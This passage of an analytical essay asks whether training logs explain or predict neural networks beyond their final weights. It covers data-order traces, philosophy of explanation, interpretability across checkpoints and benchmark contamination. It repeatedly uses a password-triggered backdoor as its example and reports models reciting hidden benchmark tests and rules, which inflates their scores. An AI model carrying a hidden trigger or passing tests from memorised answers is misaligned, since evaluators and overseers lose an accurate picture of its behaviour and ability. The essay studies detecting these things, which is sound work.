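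The timing of the measurements may have put the history predictor at a disadvantage. Hofmann and Mäder took the first one 100 updates after the last of the twelve tasks. In the six extra networks, they had repeatedly reset some units to random weights. The measurement clearly detected a reset immediately afterwards but not 100 or 200 updates later. The effects of earlier tasks on the response could have faded in the same way.

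They also searched directly for cases where the present readings were insufficient, meaning pairs of networks with different kinds of history and nearly identical readings that responded differently to training. They wanted at least eight pairs whose readings and predicted responses both matched, but found only one, and its two networks responded alike.

Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps predict an outcome only until the current state becomes informative about it. This would explain why the log helped early in long runs but did not help predict the next 100 updates. They formed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs to be tested in a new experiment, in which the same networks predict outcomes at different distances into the future.

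### Traces of history in the weights

Training history can have lasting effects on a network even if the training record adds no information beyond the network's weights. For *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Ertuğrul Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small classifiers on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. After learning the remaining digits, both trained on all ten for 10,000 updates with identical batches. In 16 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were at some point within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both at least 97%.

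Mutlu then compared their internal signals, using a score that is 0 if two networks represent the same images in equivalent ways and rises as they differ. The score averaged 0.139 across the 16 matched pairs, and paired networks disagreed on about 3% of the test images. In a separate experiment, five pairs continued for 50,000 common updates and still differed by 0.190, although their accuracies were only 0.18 points apart.

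The optimizer started afresh before the common training, so the influence of the earlier order must have come through the weights. The experiment therefore does not show that a record of the order would improve predictions of the network's future for someone who already has the weights.

The score may also include differences unrelated to the order. Mutlu reports no pairs that learned the digits in the same order but with different batches, and such pairs might differ by a similar amount. The practical effect was small. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on the networks' internal signals with 500 examples of each digit, accuracy differed by about 0.1 points between the two orders. With 50 examples, the classifiers based on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were about 0.6 points more accurate.

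Mutlu measured how much two networks differed but did not try to identify a single network's history. Ger and Barak (2026) tried this in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, using simulated recurrent networks, which feed their signals back into themselves at each time step. Four lists of numbers describe all the weights of these simple networks, and ten quantities calculated from the lists determine how training will proceed. Some of the ten affect how the network learns but not its output, as a² + w² does in the two-weight network.

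Whether such invisible quantities retain any history depends on the network and the training method. In the two-weight network, training in very small steps never changes a² − w². Since

(a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4 × (a × w)²

the starting weights and the present output together determine a² + w². Suppose the network starts with weights 1 and 1, trains until its output is 2, and then trains back to an output of 1. Its weights are again 1 and 1, and they show no sign of the detour.

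Ger and Barak found the same in linear recurrent networks, whose internal signals are weighted sums. They trained a network on one task, then another, then the first again, and all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. When they added random errors to the training targets, the invisible quantities drifted while the output stayed nearly the same. Adam also breaks the rule that prevents this drift.

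In nonlinear networks, the invisible quantities did retain history. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical networks. One network of each pair first learned to hold a value until the next input pulse, and the other learned to add up its inputs over time. Both then learned to imitate the same third network. A simple classifier could identify a network's first task from the invisible quantities. At first, it could also do so from the quantities that affect the output, because training had not made them exactly equal across the networks. After Ger and Barak added a little noise, the classifier did no better than chance on the quantities that affect the output.

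An observer who could only run these networks would need a training log to find out what their first task was, but one who could read the weights would not. The evidence comes from only 20 simulated networks, and the simulation tracked the ten quantities under idealised assumptions rather than every weight.

### Identical final observations

In *Neural Fields Encode Adaptation Geometry*, Sinha and Druga (2026) looked for the same effect in neural fields. A neural field is a small network that stores an image or a physical quantity, such as the height of a wave, by mapping each position to the value there. Sinha and Druga trained such a network on successive frames of a simulated wave, starting each frame from the weights learned on the previous one.

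Sinha and Druga prepared 384 pairs of waves that ended in exactly the same frame but were moving in opposite directions. The last frame gives no information about the direction, so a guess based on it is right 50% of the time. A linear probe that read the final weights was right 68.6% of the time, and at least 64.8% in each of nine repetitions with different data and starting weights. For networks trained only on the last frame, the probe was right 50% of the time. Sinha and Druga reset the optimizer at every frame, so the weights alone carried the information forward.

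The networks did not reproduce the last frame perfectly, and a probe that read only their reproductions was right 55.6% of the time, so part of the trace was visible in the output. Someone with the recorded frames would not need the weights to tell which way a wave is moving, because two successive frames show it.

In a further experiment, Sinha and Druga compared the weights with recorded frames. A simple classifier had to identify the physical conditions behind a simulation, either from the weights after each frame or from stacks of up to 16 frames:

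| Simulation | Chance | Recorded frames | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reacting substance (Allen–Cahn) | 25% | 65.4% | 64.4% |
| Two reacting substances (Gray–Scott) | 16.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| Fluid layers moving at different speeds | 25% | 27.7% | 34.8% |

A fixed training procedure computes the weights from the frames, so by the data processing inequality the weights cannot contain more information about the conditions than all the frames do. The classifier still did better with the weights in two of the three cases, presumably because training had put the information into a form that this classifier could use. A more capable classifier might do at least as well with the frames. For a limited observer, a network can therefore be easier to use than the record of what it was trained on, whereas in the secret password case the record was easier to use.

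Further training gradually overwrites these traces. Sinha and Druga describe this for plain gradient descent with a formula. After s further steps, the fraction of an earlier change that remains is

(1 − ηκ)ˢ

where η is the learning rate and κ measures how strongly the change affects the output. If ηκ is 0.1, about 19% of the change remains after 16 steps. If it is 0.001, about 98% remains. Changes that hardly affect the output therefore last longest, which fits Ger and Barak's finding that history survived in the invisible quantities.

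In the simulation with one reacting substance, accuracy in identifying the conditions was 64.6% with 50 training steps per frame, 69.4% with 200, and 60.1% with 1,000, although the network reproduced the frames better with every increase. The formula may not be the whole explanation, because Sinha and Druga found that erasing the longest-lasting changes did not consistently harm classification more than erasing others. In the wave experiment, the number of steps made almost no difference.

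### Data order in language models

Developers rarely publish the order of the training data, which is part of the history. *Fresh in memory* found that a model's average activations lined up in the order of its six fine-tuning stages, each of which covered a different group of famous people under made-up names. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger also trained a linear probe to tell the first group from the last, and it was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not seen. After the model had trained for 30 more epochs on all the groups mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time.

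After further fine-tuning on examples, the model itself could report which of two training stages a name had appeared in, with about 80% accuracy on names outside those examples.

This trace reflects recency and the amount of training more than the original order. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an early group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. For individual training questions, the probe identified the stage only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it did no better than guessing. All these models learned their data in separate blocks, while developers normally shuffle the data for pretraining, the long first phase of training.

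In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to predict texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early in training, even when the order was shuffled. The correlation between a text's place in the recorded training order and the probability the model gives it was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

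Such a correlation is almost useless for working out when a particular text appeared in training. Even at 0.1, someone who guessed that the better-predicted of two texts came later would be right about 53% of the time. Over many texts, however, the correlation is easy to detect. With a million texts, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times what chance would explain.

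Kuditipudi and colleagues used this to test whether one model derives from another. They examined 41 models of 1 to 12 billion weights that others had fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo base models. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one observed would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. In an OLMo model, they could still detect the order of the first epoch's data after 544 billion more tokens of training, although this took 64 million tokens of queries.

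The correlations are too weak for anyone to work out the order of billions of texts from them, but a tester who has the order file can check whether the model fits it. This test can also expose an error in the record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities match the order of the version with duplicates too closely for chance to be a plausible explanation.

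An earlier checkpoint can help trace a text to a model. The tester retrains from the checkpoint several times on the remaining data in different orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this with three versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model whose training differed only in the order of about the last 1% of the data. With 640 tokens of text, the median result would occur by chance about once in 700 tries, but the results varied widely.

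The date of the training data is much easier to estimate from a model than their order. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates the date from the verb tenses that a model associates with different years, without a record of the data order. For 13 models, the estimates differed from the end date of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for a method based on perplexity. The estimate also shifted between stages of pretraining as the data changed, so it reflects the mixture of data as well as the latest date.

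A tester who has only the model can therefore estimate, with little computation, the date when its training data end. With some labelled examples, the tester may also be able to tell which of a few fine-tuning stages a topic came from. The tester needs the order file to learn anything more detailed.

### Large models

None of these studies tests whether checkpoints or logs improve forecasts about a large language model for someone who already has its final weights, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. Kuditipudi and colleagues worked with models of up to 12 billion weights, but they asked where a model or a text came from, which is a question about the past. The relearning experiments of O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion weights and concerned the future, but they showed what history adds to predictions based on a test score, not to predictions based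 on the weights.

If detecting a 10% improvement takes about 200 test histories even with tiny networks, almost nobody could afford to train enough large models from scratch. Fine-tuning several hundred copies of one open model in different ways would be much cheaper. Researchers could then give one predictor the final weights and another the weights and the training logs, and compare how well they forecast new copies' behavior or response to further training.

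In experiments on small networks so far, logs improved forecasts early in a run, when the task was unfamiliar and the alternative was a forecast based on a crude summary of the network's current state. No study found that logs improved on a thorough examination of that state, but the one that tested this directly was too small to rule out a moderate benefit in general. Its forecasts were also of an average quantity, the fall in loss on ordinary inputs. None of the experiments tested forecasts of rare behaviour, such as a response to a secret password, where the training record should help most.

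## Whether a cause that is screened off still explains

A training record that no longer improves any prediction about a network may still help to explain the network. Prince Leopold's haemophilia is a similar case. Once we know that his daughter Alice carries exactly one faulty copy of the gene, learning about his illness does not change our estimate of the risk to her son Rupert, so it has no evidential relevance. But it still has explanatory relevance, because someone who asks why Rupert was ill will want to hear that the faulty gene came from his grandfather.

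These judgments rest on different comparisons. We test for screening off by holding Alice's genes fixed and asking whether her father Leopold's illness still changes the probability that Rupert is ill. We test whether Leopold's illness made a difference by asking what would have happened without it, letting Alice's genes change as a result. If Leopold had been healthy, Rupert would almost certainly have been healthy too.

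Given the final weights, knowing about the batch that taught a network to respond to a secret password adds nothing to a forecast of its outputs. But without that batch, training would have produced different weights, and the network might never have responded to the password.

### Salmon's screening-off rule

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by showing that it was to be expected, given some general laws and particular facts. Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected with cases such as John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we would expect that Jones would not, but the pills do not explain why he didn't.

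In Salmon's own account, a factor C helps to explain why a member of class A has property B only if it changes the probability:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, a full explanation divides a class of cases into groups until no further factor changes the event's probability within any group. It then gives the probability for each group and states which group the case being explained belongs to. The event need not be likely. For example, untreated latent syphilis explains why a patient develops paresis, a late complication, although only a small share of such patients do.

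A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing one, so this account seems to count it as an explanation. Salmon replies that a widespread drop in air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, while the barometer, which may be faulty, does not screen off the pressure. Under his screening-off rule, the pressure drop therefore replaces the barometer reading, which has no explanatory value of its own. He argues that dividing the cases by an irrelevant factor is harmful, because it leaves fewer cases in each group to learn from.

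But the rule also removes real causes. In Salmon's measles example, the virus screens off both the spots and exposure to someone with the disease. The spots are a symptom, like the barometer reading, but exposure is how the patient caught the virus. Salmon also notes that latent syphilis screens off the primary and secondary stages, although the disease passes through them first.

No rule that uses only these probabilities can tell a symptom from an earlier link in a causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if barometers caused changes in pressure, which then caused storms, the equations would be the same as they are when pressure causes both. Salmon's rule therefore treats the two cases alike. Applied to a training run, it would discard the whole training history once the complete state was known.

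### Origins and workings

Salmon later gave up the purely statistical account. *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation* (Campaner, 2013) describes how, from the late 1970s, Salmon wanted to put the "cause" back into "because". On his later view, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the interactions between them. A process is causal if it can carry a mark, so a ball in flight is a causal process because it can carry a scuff, but a moving shadow is not.

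This account allows two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation describes how something came about, while a constitutive explanation describes its internal parts and how they work together. Campaner contrasts asking how a phenomenon originated with asking why it works the way it does. The philosopher Carl Craver, who borrowed the distinction for neuroscience, criticised Salmon for attending only to origins.

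A constitutive explanation of the network with the password would identify the weights that detect the twelve letters and show how their signal changes the output. An etiological explanation would report that someone put examples containing the password into the data and that training on them produced those weights. Given the weights, the data are redundant for predicting the output, but the weights alone do not explain how they came about.

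Tracing causal processes alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an objection by Christopher Hitchcock. A billiard cue passes both momentum and a smear of blue chalk to a ball, which passes some of each to the next ball. Both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the momentum explains how the balls move. Training has the same problem, because almost every batch changes almost every weight a little. A complete trace of a run would list millions of real causes, most of which have nothing to do with the password. Finding the ones that matter requires asking what the network would have become without them.

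### Lewis on causal history

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner cause a car crash. The driver's bad upbringing, which made him reckless, is also part of the crash's causal history. Someone who blames the upbringing and someone who blames the tyre may agree about what happened but be interested in different parts of it, perhaps because one part is easier to remedy.

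Lewis adds that if a set of conditions at one time is sufficient for an event, there are also sufficient conditions at later times, and perhaps at earlier ones. The complete training state at step 900,000 is sufficient, apart from chance, for what the finished network does. The state at step 1,000 is also sufficient in this sense if all later outside input depends on the past only through the state. The earlier state can still be a cause even though the later one is sufficient.

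On this view, a screened-off cause can therefore explain, but most of a causal history is not worth telling. Lewis notes that true information can make a bad explanation because the listener already knows it, because it concerns a part of the history they don't care about, or because it is a jumble too large to take in. Giving someone 15 trillion tokens of training text to explain a model's behaviour would fail for the last reason.

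Lewis also discusses Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies do not cause the immunity, since his immunity consists in having them. Lewis accepts that they explain the fact that Walt has some property that protects him, without giving that fact's causal history. One can still ask how Walt got the antibodies. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests resembles Walt's immunity. The weights correspond to the antibodies, and training corresponds to the process by which Walt acquired them.

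Many "why" questions implicitly ask why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of his going to the other places, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over them. Similarly, a difference in training data explains why one model responds to the password while a second model with the same code and starting weights does not. To explain why the first model responds to the password but not to a misspelt version, we would describe how its weights detect the letters.

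Philosophers disagree about whether a listener's needs belong in a theory of explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) criticizes even interventionists, who value causal knowledge for its usefulness, for leaving out such pragmatic factors. Lewis held that explanation has no special pragmatics, because the faults that can spoil an explanation can also spoil information on any other subject, such as Melbourne's trams. On either view, which causes to mention depends on the question, and some questions are about origins.

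### Just-so stories about finished networks

Researchers who study the inside of a network usually look only at its final weights. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra compares this with biology before Darwin. Europeans once believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to host the cuckoo. It is hard to recognise the bird as the victim without knowing how the cuckoo's habits evolved.

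Saphra worries that researchers tell just-so stories, pleasing accounts of what a trait is for that nobody has checked against its development. They may find a neuron that responds to one subject, or an attention pattern that follows grammar, and conclude that the model relies on it. But either could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, useful early in training and unused since. Such leftovers are plausible because language models early in training behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and learn grammar only later. Either could also be a side effect that never had a use.

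One of Saphra's examples is that words with a close grammatical link tend to have similar internal representations in language models. This could mean that the model uses the structure of phrases, or that such words often occur together, like "football match". Saphra finds phrase structure more credible for some models because they learn links between nearby words first, and learn long-distance links more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases.

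Whether a finished model uses phrase structure is a constitutive question, though, and its weights determine the answer. Training history is a shortcut to that answer, as the log was for the observer with 16 runs.

Another of her examples is a question about the training process. Saphra and her coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that runs became trapped in separate regions, but one cluster might have been a stage that slower runs had yet to leave. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it during training, while some others crossed to the better cluster. Without checkpoints, the researchers would have had to train the classifiers further to tell which explanation was right.

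### What an intervention on the final weights settles

An obvious reply to Saphra is that we can switch off a feature in the trained network and see what changes. If no output changes under any conditions, the feature has no effect now, whatever it did earlier. By the Markov property, no fact about the past could overturn the results of a complete set of such experiments.

Saphra objects that real interventions usually change single units slightly, which can miss features that work together. They can also put the network into conditions unlike any in its training, so that it behaves erratically for reasons unrelated to the feature's normal role. These are reasons to doubt particular experiments, and researchers can reduce both problems by changing several features at once and by replacing a feature with its average value instead of zero. She also accepts that some claims need no history,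 such as that a neuron responds to a certain property.

Even a perfect intervention shows only what a feature does now, not why training kept it. Campaner reports that Salmon largely accepted Larry Wright's account of function, on which a trait has a function if it is there because it had a certain effect in the past. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Similarly, if switching off a neuron disturbed a model's predictions of both dates and prices, the experiment would not show whether training kept the neuron because it helped predict dates, with the effect on prices an accident.

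Neither a network's final weights nor a log of its training shows whether the network needed a structure on the way to its final state, because neither shows what a different run would have produced. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the training and running it again, using language models that learn to fill in missing words. In the original run, some attention heads, the parts that determine which other words the model draws on, abruptly began to follow grammatical relations during a short stretch of training in which the loss fell steeply. Grammatical abilities developed afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern during training, the models failed to develop those abilities, but suppressing it only briefly produced a better model.

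For the network with the password, the questions divide as follows:

| Question | What is enough to answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the network do with this input? | The final weights |
| Which weights detect the password? | The final weights and enough computation |
| Which training examples contained the password? | The training data |
| Would the network have learned it from half as many examples? | A new training run |

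### The recipe as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* that trained networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through the properties that result. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They conjecture that brains, too, are far easier to understand through the rules by which they develop and learn.

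The recipe does explain some general facts, such as why networks of this kind recognise objects at all. It is short, but working out what it produces takes a whole training run, so it explains little about why a network misclassifies a particular image. Saphra's classifiers were trained with the same recipe but different seeds, so the recipe without the seeds cannot explain why some of them generalised better than others.

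### Following features through training

Saphra proposes that researchers apply any analysis of a finished model to several of its checkpoints as well. Recent studies do this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal signals as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained a new autoencoder with 32,768 features at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. They found one feature that responds to definitions of terms and another that responds to descriptions of a substance's smell, colour or state.

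Comparing checkpoints is harder than analysing one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines how Pythia-160M, a model with about 160 million weights, turns internal signals into word predictions in its last stage. An autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones, so a list of features from the finished model is a poor guide to what the model contained early on. Separate autoencoders worked at each checkpoint, but they used many more features at a time and had no common list of features. Autoencoders trained on all checkpoints together kept a common list but needed many extra parameters.

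Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at each of seven checkpoints. They treated features at successive checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 tokens of text correlated at 0.5 or higher. Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 features per model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 stable features were present by step 1,000 of 143,000, when the model still predicted text poorly.

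Stecher and colleagues tested whether these persistent features matter more than others by replacing them with their average values in all four layers at once. They did the same with similarly broad features that had not persisted and with narrow features. The table gives the resulting rise in the model's loss, in nats, with 95% intervals.

| Features replaced | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
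| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, replacing the persistent features had the largest effect, but the interval overlaps with that of the other broad features. The gap between these two groups is clear in the larger model. There, the narrow features mattered more than the broad ones that had not persisted, the reverse of their order in the smaller model. Nearly all of the persistent features' effect in the smaller model came from 19 that respond mostly to unreadable characters and fragments of text. Replacing the other 32, which respond to things like sentence openings and word endings, had almost no effect.

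The joint test that showed the persistent features' importance was an intervention on the final model, and the training history served only to choose which features to replace together. The paper nevertheless presents their importance as undetectable by any analysis of a single checkpoint, and a standard test that removes one feature at a time did miss it. A shortlist is valuable because there are about 10¹⁰⁶ ways to choose 51 of the smaller model's 2,408 active features, too many to try. But the history may not be needed to make the shortlist, because better measurements of the final model might give an equally good one.

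Stecher and colleagues also tried to identify the persistent features from their activity at step 1,000. Their formula ranked a future persistent feature above another feature about 80% of the time. Persistent features are rare, however, and only four of the formula's 37 top-ranked features were persistent, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance.

The early start does not settle what these features do either. Each feature has a direction, which sets how it affects the model's signals. When Stecher and colleagues reset the persistent features to their directions at step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, at least as much as when they replaced the features altogether. The remaining 99% of training was therefore essential. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody prevented these features from forming to see what the model would become,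 as Chen and colleagues did with grammar.

Sparse autoencoders add uncertainty because the features they find depend partly on the random seed that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in this seed. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features appeared across seeds, and the type of autoencoder that Stecher and colleagues used was especially sensitive to the seed. A feature that seems to disappear may therefore be one that the next autoencoder failed to find. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other starting weights as a control, but the features that persist might still be the ones that any autoencoder finds easily.

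### Watching training instead of inspecting the result

If a behaviour can escape every practical inspection of a finished model, an observer may do better to watch it form during training. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* makes this argument and reports a small test. The experimenters trained a language model with 12.2 million weights on Wikipedia text and recorded how much each training example changed the weights at every step. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused the largest changes.

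This method linked one neuron in the last layer to the word "war". Switching it off changed the prediction in 130 of the 232 cases in which the model predicted "war" either before or after. The neuron was not among the ten most or ten least active on that word, so a search by activity would have missed it. The method did badly in the first layer, where switching off one neuron changed predictions involving 330 words, only eight of which the training record had linked to that neuron.

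The experiment only partly tests this argument. The model has only about 1,200 neurons of this kind, so the experimenters could probably have found the "war" neuron by switching off each one in turn, without any record of training. They also did not hide a behaviour in the model and then try to detect it. Watching training should help more in larger models, where nobody can test every combination of neurons, but the experiment did not include such a model.

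Storage is also a limit, since the record took up 882 GB, about 18,000 times as much as the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, recording every weight's change at each of a million steps would take 280,000 TB, even without breaking the changes down by training example. An investigator with saved states could instead replay a suspicious segment of training and record the changes only there, but would need to know roughly where to look.

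Some hidden properties would also escape an observer who watched every update. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the updates never change the random first layer, so to catch a trainer who had drawn that layer's numbers in a special way, the observer would have to watch the numbers being drawn, before the first training step.

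## How training history changes what a test result means

A model's weights determine its answer to every possible question, but a test contains only a few of those questions. How well the test score predicts performance on the rest depends partly on whether the model was trained on the test questions.

Suppose a model can solve 20% of a collection of 10,000 mathematics problems. If a tester picks 100 of them at random after training has ended, the score will usually fall between 12% and 28%, which is a fair estimate for the whole collection. Now suppose the tester instead uses 100 problems that have been on the internet for years, and the training data contained them with their answers. If the model has memorised the answers, it scores 100%, although it still solves only about 20% of the others.

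Ability here means the share of all 10,000 problems that the model can solve, which the weights determine. The history would therefore be redundant for an observer who could run the model on the whole collection. A tester who has only the score M has a partial measurement, and for that tester the history H can change the probability of a given ability A:

P(A | M, H) ≠ P(A | M)

### A high score on a leaked test

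Suppose a tester thinks, before the test, that a model has high ability with probability 0.3. A model with high ability gets a high score with probability 0.8, and one with low ability does so with probability 0.05. After a high score, Bayes' rule gives

P(high ability | high score) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 = 0.87

If the test was in the training data, a weak model can score well from memory, say with probability 0.7. The same score then gives

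0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 = 0.33

This is only slightly more than the 0.3 the tester started with. An able model is 16 times as likely as a weak one to get a high score on a clean test, but only 1.14 times as likely on a leaked one.

The tester often doesn't know whether the test leaked. The table assumes that a leak is equally likely for able and weak models and does not help able ones.

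| Chance of a leak, before the test | Chance of high ability, after a high score | Chance of a leak, after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.62 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 73% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 100% |

A high score is itself evidence of a leak, so a tester who was only slightly suspicious beforehand should become more so.

The 0.7 is an assumption. Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much it raised the score, because a model may retain nothing from a text it has seen. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect by experiment, using 2,048 small programming tasks that each had four possible values to fill in. A private list determined the right value, which could not be worked out from the task, so a model without the list could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Singh fine-tuned one copy of a model on half of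 the list and another on the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain (3.2 to 10.3 points), while rearranging the database or the program's interface in an equivalent way reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points. The new versions still depended on the same entries in the private list, so a model that had memorised an entry could still use it. Subtracting these figures from a commercial model's score would be a mistake, because they come from an artificial setting in which the training data contained each entry 64 times.

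### Coding tests that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug description and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. AI companies used the benchmark to compare their models for about a year and a half. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

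One reason was that many problems were defective. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

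The other reason was contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

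Incomplete problem descriptions and exposure to the problems in training make each other worse. If the tests demand a function name that the description omits, a capable programmer will probably fail, while someone who remembers the original repair will pass, so success is better evidence of exposure than of ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced an option the tests required but the description did not spell out.

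OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Pass rates on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. This second audit was about defects in the tasks, so it is not evidence that they leaked.

### Models that write out the test

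*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a preprint from November 2026, found more direct evidence in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to become assistants. Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question. The model answers and, unless stopped, keeps writing more questions of the same kind.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares these further questions with the rest of the test. It counts a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any answer options and the reference answer with none of that text in its input. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GSM8K is the mathematics test whose questions appeared in Marin's training data.

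| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, the ERNIE model wrote out the next four in their original order and reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. Marking the questions that leaked into its training data as wrong moves it from first place to last.

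The last column is a harsh correction, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.21 to 17.21. These figures imply that the model solved about 92% of the questions it had written out and about 86% of the others. Either the leak added only a few points, or the model had also memorised questions that it did not write out. Someone with the training data could check how many of the other questions were in it.

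The evidence for finished assistants is less direct. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model carries out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the results. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions contain none. Typical ranges are in music textbooks, so this one match could be an informed guess. But according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned such rules in 9 of 63 and Kimi K3 in 1. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

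The same paper compares success rates on 89 programming tasks and on versions that other researchers had altered slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the fall may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

In all these cases the evidence of a leak came from the finished models. A model that recites a long test question word for word has almost certainly trained on it, but a model that recites nothing may have trained on it too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination to be reliable across all types of leak, kinds of access and stages of training. Having the training data does not fully solve the problem either. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026)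 notes that searches for leaked questions become less accurate as training sets grow to trillions of tokens.

### When fresh questions can replace the record

By writing new questions, a tester can often avoid having to know what was in the training data. If the questions come from the collection the tester cares about, and neither they nor close copies were available during training, a weak model again has only a 0.05 chance of a high score. Suppose the leaked test left the tester with a 0.33 probability that the model is strong. A high score on the new test raises this to 0.89, and a low score reduces it to 0.09. The tester then has little use for the training record, at least for estimating average ability.

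Keeping test questions out of training data is harder than writing them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, announced in October that 60% of its index now comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. In the new version, the best closed models lead the best open-weight models by 12 points, up from 3. This may mean that open-weight models had gained more from public tests, but the company changed several tests at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the wider lead came from leaks.

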